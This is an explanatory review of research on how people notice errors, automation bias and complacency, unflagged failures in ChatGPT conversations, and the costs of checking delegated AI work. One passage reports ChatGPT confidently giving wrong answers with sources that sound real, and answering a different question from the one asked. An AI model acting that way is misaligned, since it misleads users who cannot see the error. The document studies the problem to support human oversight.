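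- **The outcome (39.5 percent).** Something turns out differently from what the person expected, or the person looks for an error they know they tend to make, such as writing last year's date in January.
- **A block (7.6 percent).** Someone tries to open a door with the wrong key and can't go any further.
- **Another person (15.6 percent).** Somebody else points out the error.

The remaining 26.2 percent were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people noticed them in a fundamentally different way. Either something reminded people of the forgotten step, or they realized they had not yet done what they set out to do.

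People can miss an error even when its outcome is visible. According to Blavier and colleagues' summary of Sellen's work, to notice an error from its outcome, a person must have expected a particular result, pay enough attention to see that it did not happen, and connect the surprise with what they did. A vague goal makes this harder.

Sellen's 1994 article *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study of nearly 600 errors. A diary can include only errors that people eventually noticed, so the percentages do not show what share of all errors each route of detection would catch. The 11.2 percent for errors noticed through the action itself is also likely too low, because few people would record a typo they corrected within a second.

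### Errors in the cockpit and on the ward

Alexander's study of airline pilots, published with Sarter in 2000, used reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential program of NASA and the US aviation regulator. Alexander reviewed 1,091 reports about commercial passenger flights and kept the 245 that described a specific crew error and gave enough detail about how somebody noticed it. In one slip, a captain understood an instruction to descend to 8,000 feet but set the altitude alert to 3,000.

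Alexander's thesis lists who noticed the error in 224 of the incidents. Air traffic controllers noticed 52.7 percent of these errors, the pilot who had erred 24 percent, the other crew member 18.8 percent and other ground staff 4.5 percent. The next table breaks down the percentages for the incidents Alexander could also classify by type.

| Who noticed the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
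| Pilot who made it | 14.0 | 25.9 | 18.9 |
| Other crew member | 25.6 | 16.5 | 22.2 |
| Air traffic control | 60.5 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Other ground staff | 0 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

The first row does not show that pilots catch their own slips more easily than their lapses and mistakes. They caught only 6 of their 43 slips, and the differences between the columns are not statistically significant. Alexander still concludes that lapses and mistakes are harder for the pilot to notice, because slips caused only 20 percent of the incidents and pilots presumably correct most slips before they lead to anything worth reporting. That is plausible and fits the laboratory results, but slips would also be scarce in the reports if pilots made few of them.

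The large share for air traffic control has a similar weakness. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a penalty, so pilots have the strongest reason to file a report when a controller has seen the violation. As Alexander acknowledges, the figure therefore does not show that controllers are the most efficient at catching errors.

Pilots caught half of their own knowledge-based errors, compared with 19 percent of errors in routine, well-practiced actions and 10 percent of rule-based errors. This was the one significant difference, and it was contrary to expectations. Alexander suggests that a pilot working out an unfamiliar problem feels unsure and keeps looking for signs of trouble, whereas a pilot applying a familiar rule sees no reason to. The explanation makes sense, but it is based on only 24 knowledge-based errors.

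Routine checks were also far more useful to the pilots than to Allwood's participants. Of 120 errors that someone in the cockpit noticed, routine checks caught 31 percent, including half of the forgotten actions. Pilots must make checks at set points in a flight, whether or not anything seems wrong, while Allwood's participants had to decide for themselves when to check.

Observer counts of errors do not depend on anyone's willingness to report them. Alexander describes a study by Barker (1962) in which an observer watched nine nurses give patients medication and recorded 93 errors, none of which the nurses had noticed. Barker estimated about 51,000 errors for a full year, compared with 36 reports filed by staff.

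The nurses had very little to compare their actions with, because they worked from medication cards that nobody checked again against the doctors' original orders. If a patient got worse, staff could attribute this to the illness or a reaction to the drug. Even a slip can stay silent when the person never looks at the right reference and the outcome has another obvious explanation.

Observers have also watched airline crews on normal flights. The crews made an average of one to five errors per flight and failed to notice up to half of them, according to research that Thomas and Petrilli (2004) cite in *Error Management Training*. Most of these errors had no consequences, which is partly why they would rarely appear in incident reports.

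### What changes when somebody else does the work

None of these studies involved AI, but they suggest that a person who did not perform an action cannot notice an error by feeling it go wrong. If the analyst types 14 instead of 41, they may feel the mistake before they look up. If an agent writes 14, the analyst can notice only by seeing the wrong figure, running into something that stops the work, or hearing about it from someone else.

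Delegation probably also makes people less likely to notice a lapse by remembering a step they had planned. Someone who planned to remove duplicate households and forgot may remember on the way home. If they had instead asked an agent for "a chart of renters", they might never have thought of removing duplicates, and so would have no plan to remember.

It is hard to say how much this loss matters. In Sellen's diary study, only 11 percent of the errors that people noticed were caught from the action itself, which would make the loss fairly small. Laboratory studies might suggest a much larger loss. People in Rizzo's experiment suddenly recognized 72 to 82 percent of their slips and lapses, and Alexander treats this sudden recognition as noticing the action itself. But Blavier and colleagues caution that Allwood's categories, which Rizzo also used, describe how people behave and not the mental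 process behind it. Some of the people who suddenly recognized a slip may have seen its result on the screen, which a person who delegates could also see.

Delegation may also make some errors easier to catch. Alexander points out that a pilot who mishears an instruction cannot detect the error by checking the flight against the instruction, because the aircraft is doing what the pilot believes the controller asked for. The controller knows the actual instruction and can see where the aircraft is going. The shop owner whose agent coded the wrong discount is in the controller's position, because the owner still knows the right rule and can check the code against it.

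The shop owner's situation is only partly like an air traffic controller's. Controllers track an aircraft's altitude as part of their job, while the owner has to think of a shopping cart that would reveal the error. And if the owner's rule is itself wrong, checking the code against what the owner intended won't reveal the mistake, whoever writes the code.

### Checking work that somebody else did

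The best test of the inference would compare people checking their own work with other people checking the same work. Research on spreadsheets covers only people checking someone else's work. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used spreadsheets that business students had built for a projected income statement. Other students each checked one spreadsheet for errors, without knowing whether it contained any. The errors were the builders' own mistakes, whereas most earlier experiments used errors that researchers had planted.

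The inspectors found 54 of 97 errors (56 percent), including 69 percent of the execution errors and 48 percent of the mistakes. Allwood's figures for people catching their own errors were 87 percent for execution errors and 52 percent for mistakes. The inspectors' rates were 18 points lower for execution errors but only 4 points lower for mistakes, as one would expect if checking someone else's work mainly makes execution errors harder to notice.

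That comparison is weak evidence, though, because the tasks and the people were different and the spreadsheets contained only 16 execution errors. The builders could also correct any slips they noticed while typing, so the ones that reached the inspectors were probably harder to see.

Two error-checking programs, one of them built into Excel, did much worse than the inspectors on the same errors, usefully flagging an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities. Aurigemma and Panko think this is probably because 84 percent of the errors were mistakes. A wrong idea about how to calculate next year's income can produce a well-formed formula, so nothing in the spreadsheet marks it as wrong. However, the students who built these spreadsheets may not be typical. In a study of 50 business spreadsheets by Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), automated tools caught about 80 percent of the errors found, although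 Aurigemma and Panko suspect that the researchers spent too little time on each spreadsheet to find many of the mistakes.

Other experiments give a rough idea of how well people inspect finished work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people found 60 percent of the errors on average in nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that software inspectors find 40 to 60 percent of errors when they work alone and 70 to 80 percent when they work in groups. Proofreaders catch about 85 to 95 percent of errors that produce a nonword, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70 percent of errors that produce a real word, such as "love" for "live". A reader can spot "ther" from its spelling alone, but has to work out what the sentence is supposed to mean to notice that "love" is wrong.

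In a 2004 experiment by Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko summarize, 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found a missing variable 58 percent of the time, more often than any other error, and a faulty lookup formula 6 percent of the time. This result is evidence against the view that omissions are especially hard to find, which is the reason *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* gives for calling them especially dangerous. An inspector who knows what a formula should include may well notice a missing variable, even if the person who built the spreadsheet never thought of it.

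Experiments comparing how well people proofread their own writing and other people's have had mixed results. Students who proofread their own essays twenty minutes after writing them missed more wrong words than students who read somebody else's, but later experiments that tracked readers' eye movements found no reliable difference. The students seem to have missed errors because they knew their text too well, rather than because they had written it, so a person who delegates a first draft might notice errors that they would miss in their own. These experiments test only finished text, so they leave out the typing errors that writers corrected at the keyboard, which are the errors that typing itself is most likely to reveal.

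People who watch work as it happens more closely resemble someone supervising an agent. Blavier and colleagues report an experiment by Doireau and colleagues (1997) in which observers noticed an operator's mistakes more easily than the operator's slips, the reverse of the usual pattern for people's own errors. This is possibly because an observer often cannot tell that an action was a slip. Someone who sees a colleague make tea does not know that the colleague meant to make coffee. But an observer is not attached to the colleague's plan and can see when it is bad. In a study by Woods (1984), also cited by Blavier and colleagues, operators in complex situations easily noticed their own slips but needed someone new to notice that they had misdiagnosed the problem.

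The observers in Doireau's experiment noticed only about 30 percent of errors. They noticed more if they were experts in the field and if they were watching when the error occurred. A novice who delegates a statistical analysis to an agent lacks that expertise, and anyone who reads only the finished report did not see the errors occur.

Even when someone notices an error, it can go uncorrected if nobody else accepts that it is one. Reason, in a passage reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety organization, writes that a mistake "can be a matter of debate" even after someone detects it. When Panko and Halverson watched teams of students build spreadsheets, they found that teams often ignored a member's warnings about certain errors. They named these "Cassandra errors", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The teams were very good at removing errors that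 are obvious once someone points them out, but very poor at removing Cassandra errors.

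## Why people miss errors made by machines

A person who delegates a task has to notice errors as an observer. This is harder when a machine does the work, because people monitor a machine less closely when it has usually been right. Psychologists call this automation complacency. They call the related tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of other available information automation bias.

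Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the machine gives no warning of a problem and the person does not act. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, either without looking at other information or despite it. Suppose the analyst's script normally lists the households it could not match. If a bug leaves the list empty one month and the analyst does not notice that 300 households are missing, the analyst has made an error of omission. Deleting 50 households as duplicates on an AI model's wrong recommendation, without comparing the addresses, would be an error of commission.

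### Missed events in flight simulators

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching a machine's failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

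After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so a system's consistency may make people complacent, as a good record may. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. They were evidently able to see the failures but missed them when they had other work. People who delegate usually have other work too, since they delegate to make time for it.

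The other founding experiment, which Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, compared people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the study. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when they passed a waypoint on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

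Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 with no prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
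| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six. The aid still improved overall performance, because it was right far more often than it was wrong.

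Both groups had the same gauges. Students without the aid did the task by watching them, so a needle in the red zone was self-revealing. For students with the aid, looking at the gauges had become a way to check the aid. In effect, the aid made some self-revealing events silent by changing what people looked at.

Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the result well. The students failed to check the aid even though they underestimated it, believing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Giving the gauges less attention did not noticeably improve their steering, and they found the experiment as difficult as the other group did.

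In Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka suggests that people like to take shortcuts. The article also compares the computer to a team member, since people tend to make less effort on shared tasks, and to an authority they hesitate to contradict. The experiment does not separate these explanations. A person might follow a wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauge, looked but trusted the computer instead, or looked without taking in the reading.

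Asking people afterwards may not settle which of these happened. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked airline pilots how they had made decisions in a simulator, the pilots were likely to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. An analyst who sincerely reports checking a source may be making the same mistake.

### Failures with and without a warning

If complacency makes people look away, a warning should help by drawing their attention back. Some evidence comes from research on cars with Level 2 automation, which steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Awareness to Intent* that researchers have mostly studied how drivers respond when such a system asks them to take over. Wang and colleagues think failures without a request are probably more common in these cars.

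The table sets some response times side by side.

| Failure | Warning | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car asks the driver to take over | Yes | About 2.7 seconds on average |
| Car in a simulator urgently and obviously needs steering | No | About 1 to 2 seconds |
| Autopilot in a simulator suddenly rolls the aircraft | No | Half of pilots within 8 seconds, the slowest after 107 |

The first figure comes from earlier research cited in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, and the second from earlier experiments summarized in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). The figures reflect the urgency of the situation more than the effect of a warning, so they don't show that drivers respond faster without one. Takeover requests typically give drivers three to seven seconds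 before a collision, and drivers take longer when a situation is less urgent. The drivers who responded within two seconds could see that the car was about to leave its lane.

Mole and colleagues' own experiment shows what happens when a silent failure is less obvious. Drivers supervised a simulated car on a bend for 15 seconds at a time. At some point, the steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift, without any alert. The drivers could take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers measured how much time was left before the car would cross the edge of the road:

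time left at takeover = time left when the failure began − reaction time

If a car would leave the road 4.7 seconds after the failure and the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, the driver has 3.2 seconds left. Drivers reacted more slowly to gentler failures, so they lost part of the extra time that a gentle drift gave them. The experiment also included a memory task that competed for their attention, because earlier studies had found that distracted drivers reacted more slowly.

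The drivers took over before the end in 85.6 percent of the trials analyzed. In some of the others, the car drifted so slightly that it would still have been on the road when the trial ended, so not every miss was dangerous. But every trial contained a steering error and watching for it was the drivers' main job, so someone who has driven for an hour without incident would probably take over less often. When the researchers used their results to simulate plausible failures on real roads, they predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

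Mole and colleagues also cite work by Piccinini and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When the system failed silently, drivers braked later than when driving manually. Similarly, the students with the aid missed events that other students saw on the same gauges.

The autopilot times come from Beringer and Harris (1997), *Automation in General Aviation*. They told 29 pilots that the study was about routine autopilot use, then made the simulated autopilot fail in four ways. Only one failure, in which the trim motor kept pushing the nose up, set off a warning light and a tone. The pilots rated that failure and a sudden roll, which had no warning, as the easiest to diagnose. An abrupt, excessive tilt is itself a sign of failure, much as a crash is in software. Even so, 31 percent of the pilots took more than 13 seconds to disconnect the autopilot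 after the roll began.

US certification tests for autopilots allowed the pilot three seconds to respond to a roll, starting when the pilot detected it. Such a standard leaves out the time it takes to notice the failure, which is the part of the total delay that varies most when there is no warning.

A warning can also come too late to be useful. In the real-vehicle tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety*, two cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. A driver who relied on the warning would have had only about a fifth of the time drivers take to respond on average.

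### Unflagged failures in ChatGPT conversations

Chatbot users often have nothing as definite as a gauge or a lane to compare the machine with. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They came from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT.

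Potts and Sudhof classified 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79 percent of these, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. In 12 percent the user reacted, for example by correcting the answer, expressing frustration or repeating the request. In the remaining 9 percent the user reacted to some problems but not others.

AI models decided what counted as a failure, in two stages:

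1. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tagged each conversation with signals such as "factual error", "intent missed" or "user expresses frustration".
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether the user had reacted to it.

Potts and Sudhof chose this method because Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of second-stage labels, compared with 86 percent when the models worked directly from the conversations. But both models read the same report, which makes agreement easier. In the first stage, they agreed only moderately about factual errors, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. High agreement also does not show that the labels are correct, and nobody asked the users whether they had received what they needed.

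Potts and Sudhof call a failure "invisible" when the user doesn't visibly react to it, which is different from the error being silent or undetected. If a user copies a script from ChatGPT, sees it crash and closes the browser in annoyance, the error has revealed itself and the user has noticed it, but the conversation would still count as an invisible failure. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops without resolving the user's problem.

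Users sent only one message in 63 percent of the conversations, which left little opportunity for a reaction to appear. In conversations with several messages, users didn't react to 50 percent of failures. That figure is a better indication of how often users missed errors than the overall 79 percent, though it still includes people who noticed and left. It could also be too low, since the AI models may have missed some of the same plausible errors that users missed.

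In some of the patterns, people take an error for good work. In what Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", ChatGPT gives a wrong answer with complete certainty, often with sources that sound real, and the user accepts it. In "the silent mismatch", it competently answers a different question from the one the user meant. Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Running the code provides a check, and many users know enough to object.

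Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models have the same problem by using four of them to generate new answers for 2,000 conversations with a single user message. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but we can conclude very little from this because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to react to them.

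### How people respond to errors they can see

Conversation logs cannot show how an error changes what someone delegates next. Two experiments did measure this, both with errors that participants could see.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. For each attempt, participants saw the intended diagram and the prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. A summary at the end gave the percentage of errors, so even inattentive participants knew the error rate.

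The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. The researchers drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants should bid exactly what the chance is worth to them.

Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three, and 21 cents after five. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

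People therefore learned only a little from visible errors. Someone who expected the tool's success rate to stay the same, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could. But it suggests that people undervalued the tool at every error rate, by 18 cents when it had made one error and by 4 cents when it had made five.

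In the second experiment, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, a study from Delft and Göttingen, asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. The answer depended on hours of sunshine *S*, temperature *T*, wind speed *W* and a random error *e*:

- Easy crop: 40 + 0.1*S* + 0.9*W* + *e*
- Hard crop: 40 + 0.15*S* + 0.55*T* − 0.3*W* + *e*

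Participants did not see the formulas. They learned that the easy crop depended heavily on wind and not at all on temperature, but they had to work out the rule for the hard crop from examples. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI system, and they earned more for accurate predictions.

During training, participants saw the AI's prediction and error for each of 20 past rounds, a graph of its errors, and feedback after ten practice rounds. In the ten rounds that counted for money, they saw neither the AI's predictions nor any feedback, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

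The random error was small but present in every round for some participants, while for others it was zero in 80 percent of rounds and often large in the rest. The researchers also made the AI unreliable on one crop for some groups. The table shows how often people delegated a crop for which the AI made the best possible predictions.

| Crop delegated | AI's record on the other crop | Small, constant random errors | Rare, large random errors |
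|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Best possible | 46% | 52% |
| Easy | Unreliable | 35% | 41% |
| Hard | Best possible | 78% | 71% |
| Hard | Unreliable | 73% | 82% |

In the main analysis, it made no significant difference whether the random errors were small and constant or large and rare. After Erlei and colleagues accounted for numeracy and attitudes to risk, people were somewhat more likely to delegate the hard crop when errors were small and constant. The researchers attribute this to participants' lower confidence in their own predictions rather than greater confidence in the AI.

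The AI's record on the other crop had a clearer effect. When people saw it fail on the hard crop, they delegated the easy one about 11 percentage points less often, although its predictions for the easy crop were as good as before. Seeing it fail on the easy crop had no significant effect on how often they delegated the hard one in one condition and, to the researchers' surprise, increased delegation in the other. So a visible error can change how often people delegate unrelated work to an AI system, though not always in the same direction.

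### How silent errors distort trust

Both experiments gave participants a full account of the AI's errors. In ordinary work, people can count only the errors they notice. If a tool makes an error in a share *e* of tasks and the user notices a share *d* of those errors, the error rate the user sees is *e* × *d*.

Suppose the analyst's AI model makes an error in 10 percent of scripts, and the analyst notices 90 percent of these errors, mostly because the scripts crash. The model also gets 25 percent of source lines wrong, and the analyst notices 10 percent of those errors. The analyst therefore sees errors in 9 percent of scripts and 2.5 percent of source lines. An analyst who learned from this experience would give the model more source lines and fewer scripts, even though it gets source lines wrong 2.5 times as often.

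Complacency could make the distortion worse over time. If a good apparent record leads the analyst to check fewer source lines, *d* might fall from 10 to 4 percent. The apparent error rate would then fall from 2.5 to 1 percent, and the model would seem to improve although it had not changed.

Some evidence links trust to missed errors. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's interactions with an AI adviser by how much they trusted it at the time. Over-reliance (relying on the AI when it was wrong) rose with trust, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 across tasks. Under-reliance rose as trust fell, with even stronger correlations. Group averages tend to give higher correlations than individual decisions, so these figures exaggerate how well trust predicts what one person will do.

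People sometimes underestimate AI, however. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether practice at finding an AI system's faults helps people rely on it appropriately. The system was right on 80 percent of tasks, but participants estimated that it was right on fewer than 60 percent. They expected to do better than the system after hearing its advice, but were right on only 64 percent. Skitka's students also underestimated their aid. Research on algorithm aversion, reviewed by Erlei and colleagues, finds that people often give too much weight to errors they have seen an algorithm make.

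These results count against a general claim that AI users are too trusting, but they fit a narrower one. If people overreact to the errors they notice and cannot react to the others, they will trust tools with self-revealing errors too little and tools with silent errors too much. Their main mistake will then be in comparing tasks, which they need to do when choosing what to delegate.

People's reports of their own trust may not capture the problem. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared groups whose AI system overstated, understated or accurately stated how likely it was to be right. The groups differed significantly in how often they disregarded its advice, but not in their trust ratings. Skitka's students similarly reported modest opinions of an aid that they rarely checked.

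The distortion is still an inference, because these experiments did not hold the error rate constant while changing how many errors people could notice. A version of the diagram experiment could do this by showing everyone the same ten diagrams, three of them wrong in ways too intricate to spot by eye, and telling only half of the participants which three were wrong. If the other half bid more for the tool, the difference in bids would measure their undeserved trust.

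### Do warnings and expertise help?

The students in Skitka's study knew from the start that the aid could fail, but this warning did little to help them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and trained some participants about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and crews missed as many events as individuals did.

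A likely reason is that wrong advice gives a trained person an occasion to check. When the computer prompts them to press a button, they can remember the training and look at the gauge. When a prompt is missing, nothing reminds them to look, so they would have to watch the gauges all the time. Most silent errors in AI work share something with both cases. A finished chart gives the analyst an occasion to check the source line, but nothing in it would prompt them to look for 300 missing households.

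Experienced professional pilots acted on a false alarm despite knowing how to check it. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which the alert system wrongly reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

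Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable for their performance did not significantly affect it. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may simply mean that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Knowledge of the task seems to help more with deciding when to delegate. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, some participants had an AI that was unreliable on the easy crop, for which they knew the rule. Among those who could predict better than the AI, only 10 to 20 percent relied on it, while those who predicted worse delegated around 55 percent of the time. On the hard crop, where nobody was given a rule, people delegated less to an unreliable AI whether or not they could do better themselves. But the participants had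 seen all of the AI's errors, so the result does not show that they would have found them on their own.

Experience with AI may also affect whether people notice its errors. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), an AI model rated how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. The most fluent users had failures in 64 percent of their conversations, compared with 24 percent for the least fluent, partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their failures were also more often visible, meaning that the user reacted to them. Visible failures made up 59 percent of failed conversations among the most fluent users and 12 percent among the least fluent.

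This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fluency ratings depended partly on whether users questioned and refined the answers. A single message objecting to a wrong answer could therefore both raise the user's rating and make the failure visible.

Fluent users did not necessarily let fewer errors through. About 19 percent of the most fluent users' failed conversations were mixed, meaning they still contained a problem the user did not react to. Counting both these and the invisible failures, about 26 percent of all the most fluent users' conversations had at least one unflagged problem, compared with about 21 percent for the least fluent. Fluent users flagged a much larger share of their failures, but they had harder tasks and more failures overall.

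## What an unnoticed error costs, and when delegation pays

A task that an AI system often gets wrong may still be worth delegating if people notice the errors at once and can easily fix them. Delegation may be a worse choice when errors are rare but stay hidden until they do damage. A simple calculation of expected cost shows whether the frequency of errors or the consequences of each one matter more.

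### The expected cost of an error

Suppose a person delegates one task, and let:

- *p* be the probability that the AI makes an error,
- *r* be the share of errors that reveal themselves,
- *f* be the share of silent errors that a deliberate check catches, which is zero if nobody checks,
- *c* be the cost of the check,
- *k* be the cost of repairing an error that someone has noticed, and
- *L* be the loss from an error that goes undetected.

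If the AI makes an error, someone notices it with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*f*, either because it reveals itself or because the check catches it. The repair then costs *k*. Otherwise the error goes undetected and costs *L*. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives:

expected error cost = p[r + (1 − r)f]k + p(1 − r)(1 − f)L

A check adds *c* to every task, including those without an error. The formula also assumes that someone acts on every signal.

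The table applies the formula to the analyst's script and source line, using invented figures. A repair costs $20, an undetected error costs $2,000, and nobody checks the work.

| | Script | Source line |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 10% | 2% |
| Share of errors that reveal themselves | 90% | 5% |
| Expected cost of repairs | $1.80 | $0.02 |
| Expected loss from undetected errors | $20.00 | $38.00 |
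| Total per task | $21.80 | $38.02 |

The AI gets source lines wrong only a fifth as often as it gets scripts wrong, but errors in source lines cost about 1.7 times as much per task. Even for scripts, silent errors account for 92 percent of the total cost, although only one script in a hundred contains one.

The source line would be the cheaper task to delegate if an undetected error cost less than about $198, or if fewer than about 82 percent of the script's errors were self-revealing.

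### When a check pays

A check turns some losses of *L* into repairs costing *k*, so it is worth making if:

p(1 − r)f(L − k) > c

Suppose the analyst can look up a figure in both surveys for $5 worth of time, and this catches 90 percent of wrong source lines. The check saves about $34 per task before its own cost, so the total cost falls from $38 to about $9. Reviewing a script's logic is harder. If the review costs $15 and catches half of the silent errors, it saves only $9.90, so the analyst would do better to skip it.

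With the best choice for each task, delegating the source line now costs $9, much less than the $22 for the script. The source line is cheaper as long as the $5 check catches more than about 56 percent of silent errors.

The order would also switch if the checks on both tasks were equally good and equally expensive, and caught more than 91 percent of silent errors. A perfect check would catch every error, so the tasks would differ only in how often the AI made an error that needed repair. Error frequency is therefore a good guide to what to delegate when checks are excellent, but a poor one when nobody checks.

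Whether to delegate at all depends on what the work costs by hand. Suppose the analyst spends $15 worth of time writing each source line and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong, all silently. The expected loss from errors is $10 per line, for a total of $25. Delegating the line costs $38 without a check and $9 with one, so delegating it pays only with a check. If the script would take $150 worth of time to write by hand, delegating it pays even without a check.

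Checks can also raise false alarms, which the formula leaves out. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) includes them in a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. If looking up the source raises a false alarm on 5 percent of correct source lines, and each false alarm costs $20 to resolve, this adds about $1 per task.

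Manufacturers have long made the same decision about whether to inspect incoming parts. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a rule that divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. The factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than this ratio, and none if it is lower. In 1985, the inspection specialist Papadakis described factories that saved money by inspecting every part, consistent with this rule. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases they had to keep inspecting every part indefinitely.

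The rule assumes a stable process, which AI users cannot rely on. If a provider updates its model, *p* and *r* may both change, and a decision not to check may no longer be right.

### How delay adds to the cost

So far *L* has been a fixed sum, but an error often does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. Safety engineers have a standard way to calculate how delay in finding a failure affects equipment. The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024), an industry guide to the mathematics of safety equipment, treats revealed failures separately from unrevealed ones, which people find only at the next test.

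Let λ be the rate of failure per day, *R* the average repair time in days, and *T* the number of days between tests. The equipment works for an average of 1/λ days between failures. After a revealed failure, it is out of order for *R* days, so the share of time out of order is:

R / (1/λ + R) ≈ λR

An unrevealed failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average the equipment has been broken for *T*/2 days when a test detects the failure. The equipment is therefore out of order for about λ(*T*/2 + *R*) of the time. Engineers often shorten this to λ*T*/2 because repairs are usually much shorter than the interval between tests. Both approximations hold only when failures are rare, meaning that 1/λ is much longer than both *T* and *R*.

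Suppose a machine fails on average once in 1,000 days, so λ = 0.001. If its failures are revealed and a repair takes half a day, it is out of order 0.05 percent of the time, or about four hours a year. If its failures appear only at tests every 30 days, it is out of order 1.5 percent of the time, or about five and a half days a year, which is 30 times as long even though it fails equally often.

Tests that miss some failures leave equipment out of order for longer. The 61508 Association counts these failures separately because they can last until the end of the equipment's service. Suppose the monthly test misses one failure in ten, and the machine stays in service for 1,000 days. The missed failures alone would keep it out of order about 5 percent of the time on average. If the test caught every failure, all the failures together would keep the machine out of order for less than a third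 of that time.

The longer an error goes undetected, the more work is built on it. Suppose an agent maintains a table of household incomes that colleagues use in two documents a day. If an error stops the next script and somebody fixes it within half a day, it affects about one document. If the error is silent and somebody audits the table every 30 days, it lasts 15 days on average and affects about 30 documents. If each document costs $20 to correct, the first error costs $20 and the second $600.

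This also suggests how often to audit. If an audit costs *c* and an error does *h* dollars of damage for each day it remains, the average daily cost is:

c/T + λhT/2

More frequent audits raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*). With a $50 audit, one error in 1,000 days and $40 of damage a day, the best interval is 50 days, which costs $2 a day in total. Monthly audits cost only slightly more, about $2.27 a day, so the analyst does not need to know the best interval precisely. Because of the square root, errors would have to be four times as frequent or as damaging to justify auditing twice as often.

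Damage may grow faster than this if people copy figures from the affected documents into new ones. If total damage grows with the square of the delay, its average is proportional to *T*²/3, and halving the interval between audits cuts it to a quarter. Because damage grows with delay, the timing of a single check matters too. A wrong source line is already wrong when the agent writes it, so checking it before the chart goes out can prevent all of the later damage.

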